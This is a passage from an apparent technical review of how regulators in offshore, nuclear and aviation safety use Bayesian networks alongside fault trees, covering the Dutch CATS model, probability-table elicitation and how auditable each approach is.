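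Røed and colleagues first list the influences on each basic event, merge any that appear more than once, draw the network and fill in its tables. Analysts do this once, then rate the current state of the influences and recalculate the risk for each new operation. A platform operator could, for example, compare a hurried shutdown by experienced staff with a longer one under less time pressure.

### Where the tree meets the network

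Time pressure affects basic events in several of the trees. Basic events that share an influence are not independent, so the usual fault tree calculation, which multiplies their probabilities, gives the wrong answer.

The misuse example shows how this can happen even when every input is correct. If an analyst keeps the tree's AND gate and uses the network of attacker skill only to supply the two miss rates, the tree multiplies those rates and gives 0.01, half the correct answer.

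Røed and colleagues therefore say that analysts can't quantify the trees and the network separately. An exact answer needs software that handles both together, such as IRIS, which the University of Maryland developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But they allow an approximation, in which the analyst calculates the basic-event probabilities in a network program and enters them in a fault tree program. The same shortcut halved the answer in the misuse example.

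The error can be much larger than a factor of two. Røed and colleagues rate each influence on a six-point scale from *a* (significantly better than the reference level) to *f* (unacceptable), and each rating raises or lowers the failure probability of the basic events it affects. In one of their illustrations, an influence has these chances of being in each state:

| State | Chance of this state | Failure probability multiplied by |
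|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| c | 0.10 | 1 |
| d | 0.06 | 4 |
| e | 0.03 | 7 |
| f | 0.01 | 10 |

Suppose three checks depend on this influence alone, and each fails once in a thousand times when the influence is in state *c*. The average multiplier is 0.865, so if the checks are calculated separately, the probability that all three fail is 0.000865³, or about 0.65 in a billion. If they are calculated jointly, it is about 24 in a billion, more than 37 times higher. Nearly all of that comes from the influence's three worst states, which weaken all the checks at once. In a full model each check would depend on several influences, which would make the difference smaller.

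The error disappears if the analysts know the state of the shared influence, because the remaining causes of failure are then separate. Røed and colleagues recommend rating as many influences as possible for the operation in question, but they don't require rating all of them. Any shared influence left uncertain still makes the checks dependent.

A reviewer who sees only the trees can't tell which calculation the analyst did, because the gates, cut sets and basic-event probabilities are the same either way. The analyst could help by drawing the network as a wheel, as Røed and colleagues recommend, with basic events on the rim and influences inside, so that anyone can see which influences affect several events. The analyst could also report both results, since the difference between them measures how much the shared influences matter.

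Adding a network can also count the same dependence twice. The fault tree may already have a beta estimated from past failures, some of which may have happened because staff were rushed. If the network then adds time pressure as a shared influence, the model includes its effect in both the beta and the network. A reviewer would have to compare the source of the beta with the list of influences to notice.

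### Filling in the tables offshore

The offshore study also tests whether analysts can fill in the network's tables. One influence, how well the leak test is carried out, has four parents: the procedures, communication with the control room, the technician's training, and the test medium. The influence and its parents each have six states, so the table has 6⁵ = 7,776 entries. Røed and colleagues think it would be unmanageable for experts to supply them one by one.

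They calculate the entries from a few judgements instead. Experts say how much each parent matters, and the analyst scales the answers into weights that add up to 1. In the example, training gets 0.429, procedures 0.286, and the other two 0.143 each. For every possible state *j* of the influence, the analyst then works out its weighted distance from the parents' states:

Zⱼ = w₁ × (steps from parent 1's state to j) + w₂ × (steps from parent 2's state to j) + …

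The probability of state *j* is proportional to e^(−R × Zⱼ), so states far from the parents' states are unlikely. To set R, the experts estimate how many times more likely the best state is than the average state when all the parents are in their best states. A ratio of 20 gives R = 1.50. Four weights and this ratio determine all 7,776 entries.

This makes the table easier to review, since a reviewer can question five judgements, but the formula adds assumptions that no expert made. Røed and colleagues themselves point out that it gives unexpectedly good and unexpectedly bad outcomes the same probability. Excellent safety awareness among badly trained staff under bad managers is therefore as likely as terrible awareness among well-trained staff under good ones. They say that most experts would consider the first much less likely, and suggest a correction that makes the method more complicated.

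Another assumption concerns parents in different states. Suppose staff competence is in state *a*, management's attention to safety is in state *f*, and the two have equal weight. Every state of the staff's safety awareness is then an average of 2.5 steps from its parents' states, so the formula gives each of the six a probability of one in six, whatever the value of R. An expert might believe that good staff make up for bad managers, or that bad managers wear them down, but probably wouldn't think all six states were equally likely.

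The study only partly shows that the method is practical. It shows that a small team can build the layers and fill in the tables, but Røed and colleagues chose many of the inputs for illustration and stopped before calculating the probability of a release. They concede that the method takes a lot of resources and that different analysts may choose different influences. They thank a Maryland researcher and the journal's referees for comments but mention no review by a regulator.

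### The FAA's model

The FAA started a much larger model of the same kind, covering all commercial air transport. *Development and Validation of a Comprehensive Hybrid Causal Model for Safety Assessment* (Roelen, Wever and colleagues, 2008) describes 31 generic event sequence diagrams for accidents in different phases of flight. Many fault trees and networks sit beneath these diagrams, and the networks trace causes back to human and organisational factors. The probabilities come from a review of commercial aviation accident and incident databases.

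These databases are probably a better source for the upper layers than the lower ones. Investigators can record that a crew took off with the wrong flap setting, but to estimate how much weak management contributes to such errors, an analyst would also need to know how common weak management is among airlines that had no accident.

The model was meant to support the FAA's System Approach for Safety Oversight programme, not the certification of aircraft designs. It didn't replace the fault trees that manufacturers use to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable.

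Roelen and colleagues say that FAA operations research analysts, principal inspectors and other experts helped review and validate the model as it developed. None of the network studies in the previous section had such close contact with a regulator's staff. But these reviewers were helping to develop a model that their own agency had started, and the abstract doesn't describe their objections. It also calls IRIS a prototype and mentions no oversight decision that relied on the model. The evidence therefore shows that a regulator supported and helped review a hybrid model, but not that it accepted one as a basis for decisions.

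### A nuclear assessor's judgement

Nuclear researchers first used a Bayesian network to model the reviewer. In *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues (1997), of City University in London and AV Nuclear in Brussels, set out to formalise how an independent assessor combines very different kinds of evidence when advising a safety authority on whether to license a computer-based system. The evidence includes verification reports, the designers' reputation and commercial pressure on the manufacturer.

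Their network has 28 nodes and covers only the first stage of development, up to the specification of the computer system. It ends in a node for the adequacy of that specification, with five states from "awful" to "wonderful". The assessor filled in most of the probability tables directly, often starting from the frequencies in earlier safety cases and correcting for the small sample. One table, for the performance of the design process, needed 324 entries. Fenton and colleagues considered adding an intermediate node to shrink it, but the assessor preferred the original structure, and they left the table incomplete.

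They could still run the network by fixing some of its nodes. The results below show how the assessor's modelled opinion of the specification changes with the apparent quality of the manufacturer's verification (in per cent):

| Manufacturer's verification appears | Awful | Unsatisfactory | OK | Good | Wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 7.1 | 28.6 | 50.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Unsatisfactory | 4.4 | 57.1 | 33.8 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
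| Good | 7.3 | 17.9 | 57.5 | 16.0 | 1.3 |

Fenton and colleagues point out that an unsatisfactory report lowers confidence, as one would expect. They don't comment on the first column, where a bad report makes an awful specification less likely and a good report makes it slightly more likely. By Bayes' theorem, the tables imply that the manufacturer's verification is only about a third as likely to appear unsatisfactory when the specification is awful as when it is merely unsatisfactory. The assessor may have had a reason for this, or one of the tables may contain an error. A reviewer could find the problem in minutes by running the network with a few simple pieces of evidence, but not by reading the diagram.

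Tracing the numbers to their sources would be much harder. The assessor kept the identities of the earlier systems, manufacturers and licensees secret, even from the other modellers, out of professional discretion. An outsider could therefore challenge a probability as implausible but couldn't check it against the cases it was based on.

Only the assessor whose beliefs the network represented reviewed it against experience. Fenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weakness, because a network may capture an expert's beliefs badly without the expert noticing. They present the work as research and report no licensing decision that used it. In a follow-up, *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (1998), Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues completed the large table and had a working network, but wrote that tables of this size raise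 difficult questions about how to obtain the numbers.

### A failure probability for protection software

The later American work had the more specific purpose of estimating the probability of software failure. Plants are replacing analogue controls with digital ones, and an existing risk assessment can include software failure only as an event in its event trees or fault trees, which requires a probability. The NRC paid Brookhaven National Laboratory, working with Korean researchers, to build a network for this. The resulting NRC report, *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model for Quantifying the Probability of Software Failure* (2018), uses the network to supply a probability to a tree, as hybrid causal logic does.

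The network divides software development into five phases, from requirements to installation. For each phase, it estimates how many defects the developers introduce and how many they find, based on the quality of their work and of their checks. Undetected defects pass to the next phase. The network then converts the number of remaining defects into a probability that the software fails when the plant needs it, assuming for simplicity that the two are proportional. Experts reviewed the structure, supplied the general probabilities, and then rated two trial systems: one for a test reactor in Idaho and a Korean prototype.

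In November 2014, before the experts had supplied the probabilities, Tsong-Lun Chu of Brookhaven presented the work to a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which advises the NRC. Antonescu and Lai (2015), in *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee*, record that the members were sceptical because the experts might be biased and because it is difficult to convert fault density into a failure rate.

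In the transcript, Dennis Bley, a member, asked what a network offered that a set of truth tables didn't. Dana Powers, another member, answered that a network could easily hold a range of expert opinion instead of a single value. Bley also thought that estimating the number of faults in the code resembled the software reliability models of 40 years earlier, and doubted that it would help the NRC much.

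Chu conceded that there was "no strong basis" for such numbers. One idea was to assume that software fails at some fraction of the hardware's failure probability, perhaps one in a hundred thousand, and work backwards to the conversion from faults to failures. The network's answer would then have depended heavily on the figure the analysts assumed at the start. A better source is the operating experience of protection-system software, which the NRC report lists among the material for this step.

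Chu also said that Bev Littlewood, who had helped build the 1997 network and was now a consultant on this one, had become "somewhat negative" about using networks for software. According to Chu, Littlewood worried about the complexity of the models and had found an example in which more failure-free testing could count against the software. Bley said this made no sense to him and asked for the paper. Chu's account is second-hand, but the "awful" column in the 1997 results shows the same kind of reversal.

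The final model partly addresses the objection about experts. Its table entries are probability distributions that reflect how much the experts differed, and the analysts repeated the calculation without the most divergent opinions. These steps test the effect of disagreement, but a bias shared by all the experts would still affect the result. People familiar with the two trial systems rated how well the developers had worked, and they may have been generous.

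No regulator relied on the result. The NRC report presents the work as a demonstration of feasibility and calls using its results in regulatory decisions "inappropriate" because the researchers had limited data and incomplete knowledge of both systems. Idaho National Laboratory has since developed BAHAMAS, another network that traces software failures to human errors during development and doesn't rely on test data.

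The NRC hasn't shown a preference for fault trees for this task. The agency licenses digital systems on deterministic criteria, which are design requirements such as redundancy and independence that a system either meets or doesn't. NRC staff told the subcommittee that a reliability calculation can offer insights but isn't enough to establish reasonable assurance of safety. According to the NRC report, researchers have proposed fault trees for digital systems but haven't shown that they capture the dependencies adequately. Chu made a fair comparison with human error, for which nuclear risk assessments already include probabilities despite almost no data on how operators behave in accidents. The nuclear record is therefore stronger evidence that software failure is hard to quantify than that networks are unacceptable.

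If the NRC accepted such a network, reviewers would still have to check how it connects to the plant's fault trees. For example, if one company wrote the software for two protection systems that back each other up, an analyst who ran the network separately for each would miss how weak testing at that company affects both. The NRC's research plan leaves dependencies between digital systems, including common-cause failures, for future work.

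## The Dutch causal model for air transport safety and its reception

The Dutch Causal Model for Air Transport Safety (CATS) is probably the best-documented large network built for a safety regulator. It covers a commercial flight from gate to gate and has about 1,400 nodes, fifty times as many as the nuclear assessor's network of 1997. Its builders started with event sequence diagrams and fault trees, converted them into a single network, and recorded the source of each number. These records make it easier to distinguish problems caused by the network from those with other causes.

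### A model required by law

Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport grew quickly in the 1990s and planned a new runway. In October 1992, a Boeing 747 freighter crashed into an apartment building in the city, killing the four people on board and 39 on the ground. The government had already adopted the principle that airport growth must not increase the risk to people living nearby, but it struggled to turn this into a legal limit. The hardest part was group risk, the probability of an accident that kills many people on the ground at once. Roelen (2008), in *Causal risk models of air transport*, recounts that every proposed limit proved unattainable almost immediately.

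In 2001, the Dutch parliament amended the aviation law to require a causal model by 2005. The model was supposed to show that extra traffic would not raise group risk above its 1990 level. The statistical model then in use relied on average accident rates, so it couldn't show how to prevent accidents. A causal model could help with that, but it couldn't control group risk, which also depends on how many people live near the runways. According to Roelen, who helped build both CATS and the FAA's model, the ministry and parliament "completely misunderstood what it could do".

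After a demonstration phase in 2001 and 2002, aviation companies stopped contributing because they doubted that a complete model was feasible and did not want the ministry to use it for enforcement. The government then dropped the strict requirement. The project's final report, the Netherlands Ministry of Transport's *Causal Model for Air Transport Safety* (2009), dates this to 2003 in the summary and 2004 in the preface. The dispute came before work on the CATS network began, so it isn't evidence against Bayesian networks.

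The ministry went ahead with a different aim, to make flying itself safer. A consortium led by Delft University of Technology, which included DNV and the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, worked on CATS from July 2005 to October 2008. The advisory group had members from the FAA, the UK Civil Aviation Authority, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, as well as from the airline KLM and Schiphol Airport. The authorities could follow and comment on the work without committing to use the model.

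### From 33 diagrams to one network

The consortium began with 33 event sequence diagrams, each for one type of accident. NLR had drawn up the original set and already estimated its probabilities in a project for the FAA. One of the simplest diagrams starts with a pilot becoming spatially disoriented, which happens about 84 times in a billion flights. In 38% of these cases the crew fails to keep control, so the aircraft hits the ground about 32 times in a billion flights.

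Fault trees supply the probabilities in the diagrams. Most gates in the trees are AND gates that combine a hazard with the failure of the barrier that should have stopped it. More compact trees were possible, but the consortium found this longer form easier to discuss with the industry's technical experts.

At more than 100 places in the model, someone has to act to prevent an accident. The consortium built three small networks to estimate how often people fail to do so, one each for flight crews, air traffic controllers and maintenance technicians. In the flight crew network, the probability of an error depends on factors such as fatigue, training, workload and the weather.

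The consortium then converted the diagrams, the trees and the three human performance models into one network with about 5,000 arrows. Unlike hybrid causal logic, CATS therefore has no join between models where an analyst can lose the dependence between failures. For example, it can represent the connections between abandoned landings, fuel starvation and engine failure in a single calculation.

The network also avoids some of the enormous tables that made the offshore study difficult, because many of its variables are continuous. An arrow between two such variables has a conditional correlation, a number for how strongly the two move together once other influences are fixed, instead of a table with a row for every combination of states. This is one reason the whole model needed only a few thousand numbers. But it is harder to tell whether a correlation is right than whether a failure rate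 is, and few reviewers have practice in judging correlations.

The network's 1,400 nodes form about 979,000 pairs, and more than 970,000 of these have no arrow between them, which is more than any reviewer could consider. But about 1,200 of the nodes are events from the original diagrams and trees. Every node has a code that refers back to its place in the diagrams, so a reviewer who doubts part of the network can look up the corresponding sequence and check its logic.

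### Keeping track of the numbers

A separate database, called CATSPAWS, holds the source of every number in the model and the way the consortium derived it. The diagrams and trees also display each probability in one of four colours:

| Colour | Origin of the number |
|---|---|
| Green | Counts of events and of flights |
| Blue | The mix of causes among recorded events |
| White | Calculation from other numbers in the model |
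| Yellow | Expert judgement |

In one fault tree, flight crews handle the aircraft wrongly during the take-off run about 4.6 times in a million take-offs, and the tree divides this figure equally among poor training, poor handling and bad weather. The equal split could come from three accidents with three different causes, or from someone who did not know how to divide the total. A reviewer can use the colours to see which kind of evidence supports the split, then look up the details in the database.

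The colours are a good answer to the complaint that a guess looks the same as a measurement once it is in the model. They aren't specific to networks, though, since they appear on the event sequence diagrams and fault trees, and any fault tree analyst could adopt them. They also describe only the numbers, so a reviewer can't use them to judge how good the evidence is for an arrow.

The ministry supplied an international database of about 35,000 accidents and incidents, but many entries were incomplete. For example, only a few per cent of the reports on flights into terrain had any information about the warning system that should have alerted the crew. The consortium went back to the original investigation reports where it could. It also loaded 8,969 occurrences into a program that avoids counting accidents twice by letting each occurrence pass through an event only once.

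DNV calculated every fault tree in two directions. It first worked from the top down, dividing the probability of the top event among the possible causes. It then worked from the bottom up, recombining the causes through the gates to check that they gave the same top event probability. This catches mistakes in arithmetic and in how the tree was built, but it can't reveal an error in the original total or its division among causes, because the second calculation starts from the results of the first.

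The consortium also rebuilt the trees independently as networks, which tests whether the calculations follow the gates. Someone other than the responsible analyst reviewed each part of the work, and DNV recorded the reviewer's name. The depth of each review depended on how well the analyst had done in earlier reviews. This was a sensible use of limited time, but it meant that the most trusted analysts received the least scrutiny.

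Some errors still reached the final report. The consortium estimates that an accident costs €8.0 million on average, or €240 per flight, and divides this cost among four categories whose shares (59%, 38%, 4% and 10%) add up to 111%. The two averages also imply 30 accidents per million flights. Elsewhere, the consortium estimates 0.56 fatal accidents per million flights and says that 22% of accidents are fatal, which implies only about 2.5 accidents per million. The figures are compatible only if the cost calculation counts many more minor events as accidents. The consortium calls these estimates preliminary, and they come from the part of CATS that deals with consequences, so the network's form didn't cause the errors. But the errors show that documenting the inputs well doesn't guarantee that someone has checked the outputs.

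### Fitting the model to history

Building and calibrating CATS used all the available data, so there was no separate set of accidents on which to test the model. The consortium describes independent validation against data as impossible. Fault trees that used the same accidents would have had the same problem.

The network also made the model harder to check against the historical record. The consortium first calibrated the model with the dependencies left implicit in the numbers, and could then compare every type of accident directly with history. After it made the dependencies explicit and recalibrated the model, parts of the network were no longer directly comparable, because the historical rates already include the effects of the dependencies.

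The misuse example shows how this happens. Suppose the only record of the reviewers' work covers attempts that the filter missed, and the reviewers miss 20% of those. An analyst can multiply the filter's miss rate, 0.10, by 0.20 to get the right total, 0.02, and both inputs match the record. If the analyst then adds attacker skill as a common cause, the reviewers' miss rate has to be 0.10, their rate across all attempts, or the model will count the effect of skill twice. The new figure is correct, but it doesn't appear in the record.

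In CATS, the consortium kept the total frequency of accidents at its historical level by adjusting the numbers responsible for the largest discrepancies. This made large percentage errors unavoidable elsewhere, and the consortium tried to confine them to events that contribute little to the total. The figure for a rare type of accident may therefore be badly wrong even though the total matches the historical level. An analyst who adds common-cause events to a fault tree has to make the same kind of adjustment, but usually for only a handful of events.

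After the consortium added the influence of management, the network needed a third calibration, which the consortium couldn't finish within the project. The size of the influence also rested entirely on expert judgement. The consortium looked for evidence in 687 audits of 73 maintenance companies by the Dutch inspectorate, 383 of which had produced findings. The companies differed in their weaknesses, but some of the differences may have come from what the inspectors chose to look at. The consortium also lacked incident data for the aircraft that each company serviced, which it needed to connect the findings with risk.

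Lin (2011), in *Safety Management and Risk Modelling in Aviation*, writes that the consortium had settled the general structure of CATS and its management model before Lin joined as a doctoral researcher, and that there was time for only partial changes. Lin thinks the strong emphasis on quantification restricted what the management model could include, because some influences, especially organisational ones, are too complicated to express easily in numbers. This restriction applies whenever the analysis must produce a probability, whether the analyst uses a Bayesian network or a fault tree.

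The consortium also warns that errors of a factor of 1.5 in each layer of the model "build up quickly to orders of magnitude". Six such errors in the same direction would change the result by a factor of more than eleven. The consortium defends the model by arguing that the expert opinions aviation authorities usually rely on are just as uncertain. I think that comparison is fair, although people may trust a model's figure of 32 in a billion more than an expert's "very rarely".

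### What the users asked for

The consortium interviewed possible users in two rounds, seven people in the first and nine in the second. All belonged to the project's expert or advisory groups, so they already knew the general approach. They wanted results that were quantified, reliable and understandable, and said the model "should not be a black box". In the second round, the consortium asked how to make the model transparent. The interviewees replied that users need an explanation in operational terms, whereas specialists need access to all the details so that they can review them.

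When the interviewees made the "black box" remark, they were stating what they wanted from a model that didn't exist yet, not criticizing Bayesian networks. They would presumably have asked the same of a very large set of fault trees.

Their more immediate complaint was that CATS had no clear goal, which they felt was hampering its development. Roelen adds that many users couldn't say, except in very general terms, how or when they would use such a model. The ministry wanted it to cover all of commercial aviation in as much detail as possible, and the interviews led to a further requirement that the general public should be able to understand it. Airlines and the airport had more urgent concerns, such as a rise in overspeed warnings on one airline's Boeing 777s or changes in the number of bird strikes at Schiphol, and were sometimes frustrated that they couldn't recognise these problems in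 the model. Roelen thinks it isn't practical to build one model that answers both kinds of question.

The consortium responded to the request for transparency with extensive documentation and the source database. These probably meet the specialists' needs, but they don't explain the model to an airline manager in operational terms. The interviewees had suggested a series of test sessions in which users could try the model and comment on it, but the ministry told the consortium not to spend any more on discussions with users outside the pilot sessions. As a result, the project produced little evidence about whether users found the finished network understandable, although it was an unusually good opportunity to find out.

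Roelen considers fault trees and event trees simple, which makes them transparent but limits what they can represent. Bayesian networks, in Roelen's view, are better at representing "soft" influences, such as the effects of management, but are less transparent. Roelen therefore recommends using trees for the upper layer that users see, with networks underneath where the details require them. Roelen has long experience with both, so this opinion carries some weight, but it isn't based on a test with readers.

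### Limits with other causes

At the end of the project, the consortium compared CATS with 44 requirements from the ministry and potential users, and considered most of them fulfilled. The table lists some of the requirements CATS didn't meet and the model's other main limits, with my assessment of whether fault trees would have done better.

| Limit | Main cause | Would fault trees have avoided it? |
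|---|---|---|
| No test on independent data | Calibration used all the data | No |
| Some diagrams, such as the one for fires on board, combine several phases of flight | Too little data for each phase | No |
| No comparison of a safety measure's costs and benefits | No data on what measures cost | No |
| No link between events in the model and the regulations that apply to them | Outside the original scope, and unfinished when the project ended | No |
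| No estimate of how inspections affect risk | Nobody had measured the effect | No |
| Few features for different kinds of user | The ministry postponed the work | No |
| Parts of the model not comparable with historical rates | Explicit dependencies | Only by leaving most dependencies implicit |
| Readers need software to explore the whole model | Size and the network form | Partly, since a reader can follow one tree at a time |

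The network form is the main cause of only the last two limits. The last one matters a good deal for auditing, because a reader can understand one fault tree from a large collection on its own, whereas the numbers in one part of CATS may depend on arrows from many others. But the consortium kept and documented the original trees, so a reviewer could still start with those.

When the project ended, CATS was not linked to regulations and did not include the effect of inspections. These were serious gaps for a regulator. In the preface to the final report, the ministry's director general for aviation said that the ministry intended to use CATS to support risk-based oversight, which means concentrating inspections where they would reduce risk most. To do this, an inspectorate would need to know which events a rule is supposed to prevent and how far inspections make those events less likely.

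### What the authorities did with it

It isn't clear whether the Netherlands Ministry of Transport ever used CATS for risk-based oversight. Its report presents this only as an intention, and the later work on CATS that I describe below is research. The consortium expected slow progress. It pointed out that a causal model for Dutch chemical plants took about 20 years to get from conception to law, and said that CATS should first serve as an additional input to safety decisions, once further validation was complete.

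The ministry wanted an outside review of the model, and in October 2008, as the project was ending, a University of Maryland team produced one for the Dutch aviation directorate, *Peer Review of Causal Model of Air Transport System (CATS)* (Mosleh, Groth and colleagues, 2008). The university's public record of the review doesn't include its findings, so it doesn't show whether the reviewers approved of the model. The review was also less independent than its origin suggests, because Ali Mosleh belonged to the project's own group of experts. The final report's section on scientific peer review lists seven papers by consortium members and doesn't mention the Maryland review. Journal referees can judge whether an approach is sound, but they are unlikely to check the several thousand numbers in a model.

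In *System Level Risk Analysis of New Merging and Spacing Protocols*, an early application of CATS, Singuran (2008) studied a NASA proposal for spacing aircraft more precisely as they approach a runway. The proposal would reduce radio traffic between pilots and controllers, so Singuran added a node for total transmission time that connects the flight crew and controller models. With separate fault trees instead of a single network, an analyst would have had to change the probability of human error in every tree where it mattered. However, this was a master's thesis supervised by Roger Cooke, who had helped to develop CATS, so it is evidence only that the model worked for people close to it.

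Other organisations have taken more interest in the diagrams and trees than in the network. ASCOS, an EU research project on certifying new aviation systems, produced its own risk model in 2014. In *Risk models and accident scenarios in the total aviation system*, Roelen, Verstraeten and colleagues (2014) describe how they adapted the event sequence diagrams and fault trees from CATS and built the model from those alone, with 29 initiating events. One co-author worked for the UK Civil Aviation Authority. Roelen and colleagues write that the "great advantage" of both kinds of diagram is that very complex systems can be analysed with a very simple set of rules and symbols.

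They also report that the FAA based its Integrated Safety Assessment Model partly on CATS and a European model for air traffic management. This is the clearest sign that an aviation authority used the Dutch work. The FAA's model helps users evaluate changes to air traffic systems, airports and aircraft under the US modernisation programme. Like CATS, it represents accidents as sequences of events with possible causes. However, building on CATS doesn't show that the FAA accepted the network.

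ASCOS also had trouble modelling management, as CATS had. Roelen and colleagues conclude that representing safety management and safety culture in the model isn't feasible. Measures of safety culture are better for following trends or comparing organisations than for estimating how often something fails. One weakness in an organisation can also affect several events in the fault trees by different amounts. As a stopgap, they suggest that experts choose a multiplier for the probability of each affected event, as Eurocontrol and the FAA already do in their models.

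The stopgap is reasonable for an organisation whose safety culture the analysts have already assessed. For a whole industry, an average factor would hide the fact that several barriers tend to be weak at the same badly run company, the error that the offshore example illustrated.

ASCOS may also have inherited a gap from CATS. The Dutch consortium took its collision fault trees from Eurocontrol, whose versions included explicit common-cause events. It removed those events because the network would represent the dependencies instead. Anyone who reuses the CATS collision trees without the network therefore has to put the common-cause events back.

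## Whether reviewers can check the probability tables

CATS needed only a few thousand numbers, so its builders could record a source for each one. Most networks use conditional probability tables, which are much harder to source because often nobody has observed the combination of circumstances in a given row or asked an expert about it.

### How fast the numbers grow

A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no parents has a table of 2⁵ = 32 rows. Each row needs only one probability, because the probabilities of "yes" and "no" sum to 1. If the variable and its five parents all have three states, the table has 3⁵ = 243 rows with two probabilities each, or 486 numbers. Krugla (2008), in *Aviation Risks with continuous/discrete non parametric BBNs*, a master's thesis from the CATS project, gives the example of a three-state variable with seven three-state parents, whose full table has 6,561 entries.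 In a fault tree, five basic events under a gate need five numbers, and the gate needs none.

Large probability tables are hard to read. According to *User Interface Tools for Navigation in Conditional Probability Tables* (2013), some software splits them into separate views, and moving between these takes users considerable mental effort. Filling in the tables is even harder because experts must judge how several causes act together. Structured questioning only partly eases this burden, according to *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025).

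Modellers can sometimes collect many probabilities directly from experts. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013) describes a scale marked with both words and numbers that let experts quickly give many probabilities for a model of cancer treatment. More often, modellers ask for a few numbers and fill in the rest with a formula, which a reviewer also has to check.

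### Noisy-OR

The best-known formula is noisy-OR, for a yes-or-no event with several yes-or-no causes. The expert says how likely each cause is to produce the event by itself. A further number, the leak, covers everything the model leaves out. The event fails to happen only if the leak and every cause that is present all fail to produce it:

P(event) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

The product includes only the causes that are present. For five causes and a leak, the modeller supplies six probabilities instead of 32, but must assume that each cause acts independently of the others.

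Suppose that five conditions can make the review in the misuse example miss an attempt. The leak is 0.05. The account's history may be missing (0.10), its current activity may be hidden (0.10), the reviewer may be rushed (0.20) or new to the job (0.30), and the messages may be in an unfamiliar language (0.15). Six of the 32 rows look like this:

| Conditions present | Calculation | Probability of a miss |
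|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.95 | 0.05 |
| History missing | 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 | 0.145 |
| Activity hidden | 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 | 0.145 |
| Reviewer rushed and new | 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 | 0.47 |
| History missing and activity hidden | 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 | 0.23 |
| All five | 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.85 | 0.63 |

An expert would reject the fifth row, which gives a 0.23 probability of a miss when the reviewer has neither the account's history nor its current activity. A reviewer who lacks one can usually judge the account by the other, but a reviewer who lacks both has no basis for a judgment, so the probability should be close to 1. Both are missing in eight of the 32 rows, and the formula gives those rows probabilities between 0.23 and 0.63. The table therefore makes the review look much safer than it is.

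The formula gives the wrong probability because noisy-OR treats every cause as an input to an OR gate, and these two conditions belong under an AND gate. Safety engineers build in redundancy, so this mistake is likely in the systems that safety reviewers look at. The modeller can fix it with one more number, by adding a sixth cause, "neither source available", and giving it a probability close to 1. A reviewer can look for such cases without reading the whole table, because five causes form only ten pairs, and an expert can consider ten rows in one sitting.

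*Aviation causal model using Bayesian Belief Nets to quantify management influence* (Roelen, Wever and colleagues, 2003) describes the use of a similar rule in a forerunner of CATS. The rule works out the probability of an event under several causes from its probability under each cause alone. It failed for crews that should abandon a landing. On most approaches there is no reason to abandon the landing, so it hardly matters whether the crew is alert. When bad weather or a wrong flight path does call for it, a crew that isn't alert may land anyway. The two causes together therefore have a far greater effect than the rule allows. Where they found the rule unacceptable, Roelen and colleagues asked experts about the combinations instead. They also warned that assessments need good documentation to keep them from becoming "slipshod and non-traceable".

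There is no general reason to expect noisy-OR to fit. *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, a review by Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), cites a study of three existing networks. In two of them, an extension of noisy-OR to variables with more than two states fitted up to half of the tables well. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, which describes software for defence problems, states that parents "seldom act independently".

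### Ranked nodes

The ranked nodes method is for variables whose states have a natural order, such as low, medium and high. It places each state on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average of the parents' positions. It then spreads the variable's probability around that average, with the same variance in every row. Five weights and a variance can replace the 486 numbers in the three-state table. The offshore study used a similar formula, based on weighted distances.

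The average assumes that a good state of one parent makes up for a bad state of another, so an experienced review team with no time to work would be rated as middling. A modeller who thinks the worst influence dominates can use a weighted minimum instead, which would rate the same team as poor. A weighted maximum would rate it as good. Neither the diagram nor the finished table records who chose the function or why.

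This choice and others like it can change the answer a great deal, as Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support*, found at a Brazilian software laboratory. They built two networks to estimate the value of proposed software features and screen designs, with two practitioners as experts for each. They then filled the large tables of each network in two ways, with ranked nodes and with a weighted-sum method. In the weighted-sum method, experts describe combinations of parent states that naturally go together, and the algorithm averages their answers to fill the other rows. The diagrams and all the other inputs were the same. For three of the designs, the networks gave these probabilities for the design's value (in per cent):

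| Design | Weighted sum: low | Medium | High | Ranked nodes: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (chosen by the team) | 21 | 3 | 76 | 0 | 6 | 94 |
| 3 | 77 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | 24 | 6 | 70 | 0 | 95 | 5 |

Perkusich and colleagues measure the gap between the two sets of probabilities as half the sum of their absolute differences, so 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The median gap was 0.30 for features and 0.34 for designs, and the gap for design 6 was 0.89. Both methods still put the team's two chosen designs in first place, so a reviewer who compared only the rankings would have concluded that the choice of method hardly mattered.

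Across all 16 features and designs, ranked nodes gave "low" a probability that rounded to zero, whereas the weighted sum gave it between 3% and 77%. This difference would matter a lot in a safety case, because if "low" stood for a serious failure, ranked nodes would have shown almost no risk.

The experts had also recorded the result they expected in 15 test scenarios. The weighted sum matched 13 and ranked nodes matched 8, and all seven of the ranked nodes' misses were too favourable. This test compares the methods with expert opinion rather than observed outcomes. The experts had reviewed the weighted-sum tables while building them, which may explain some of that method's advantage. In the features network, a specialist in Bayesian networks had picked the weighted maximum for all six generated tables, so one strong factor could offset a weak one. Perkusich and colleagues don't measure how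 much of the difference came from this choice.

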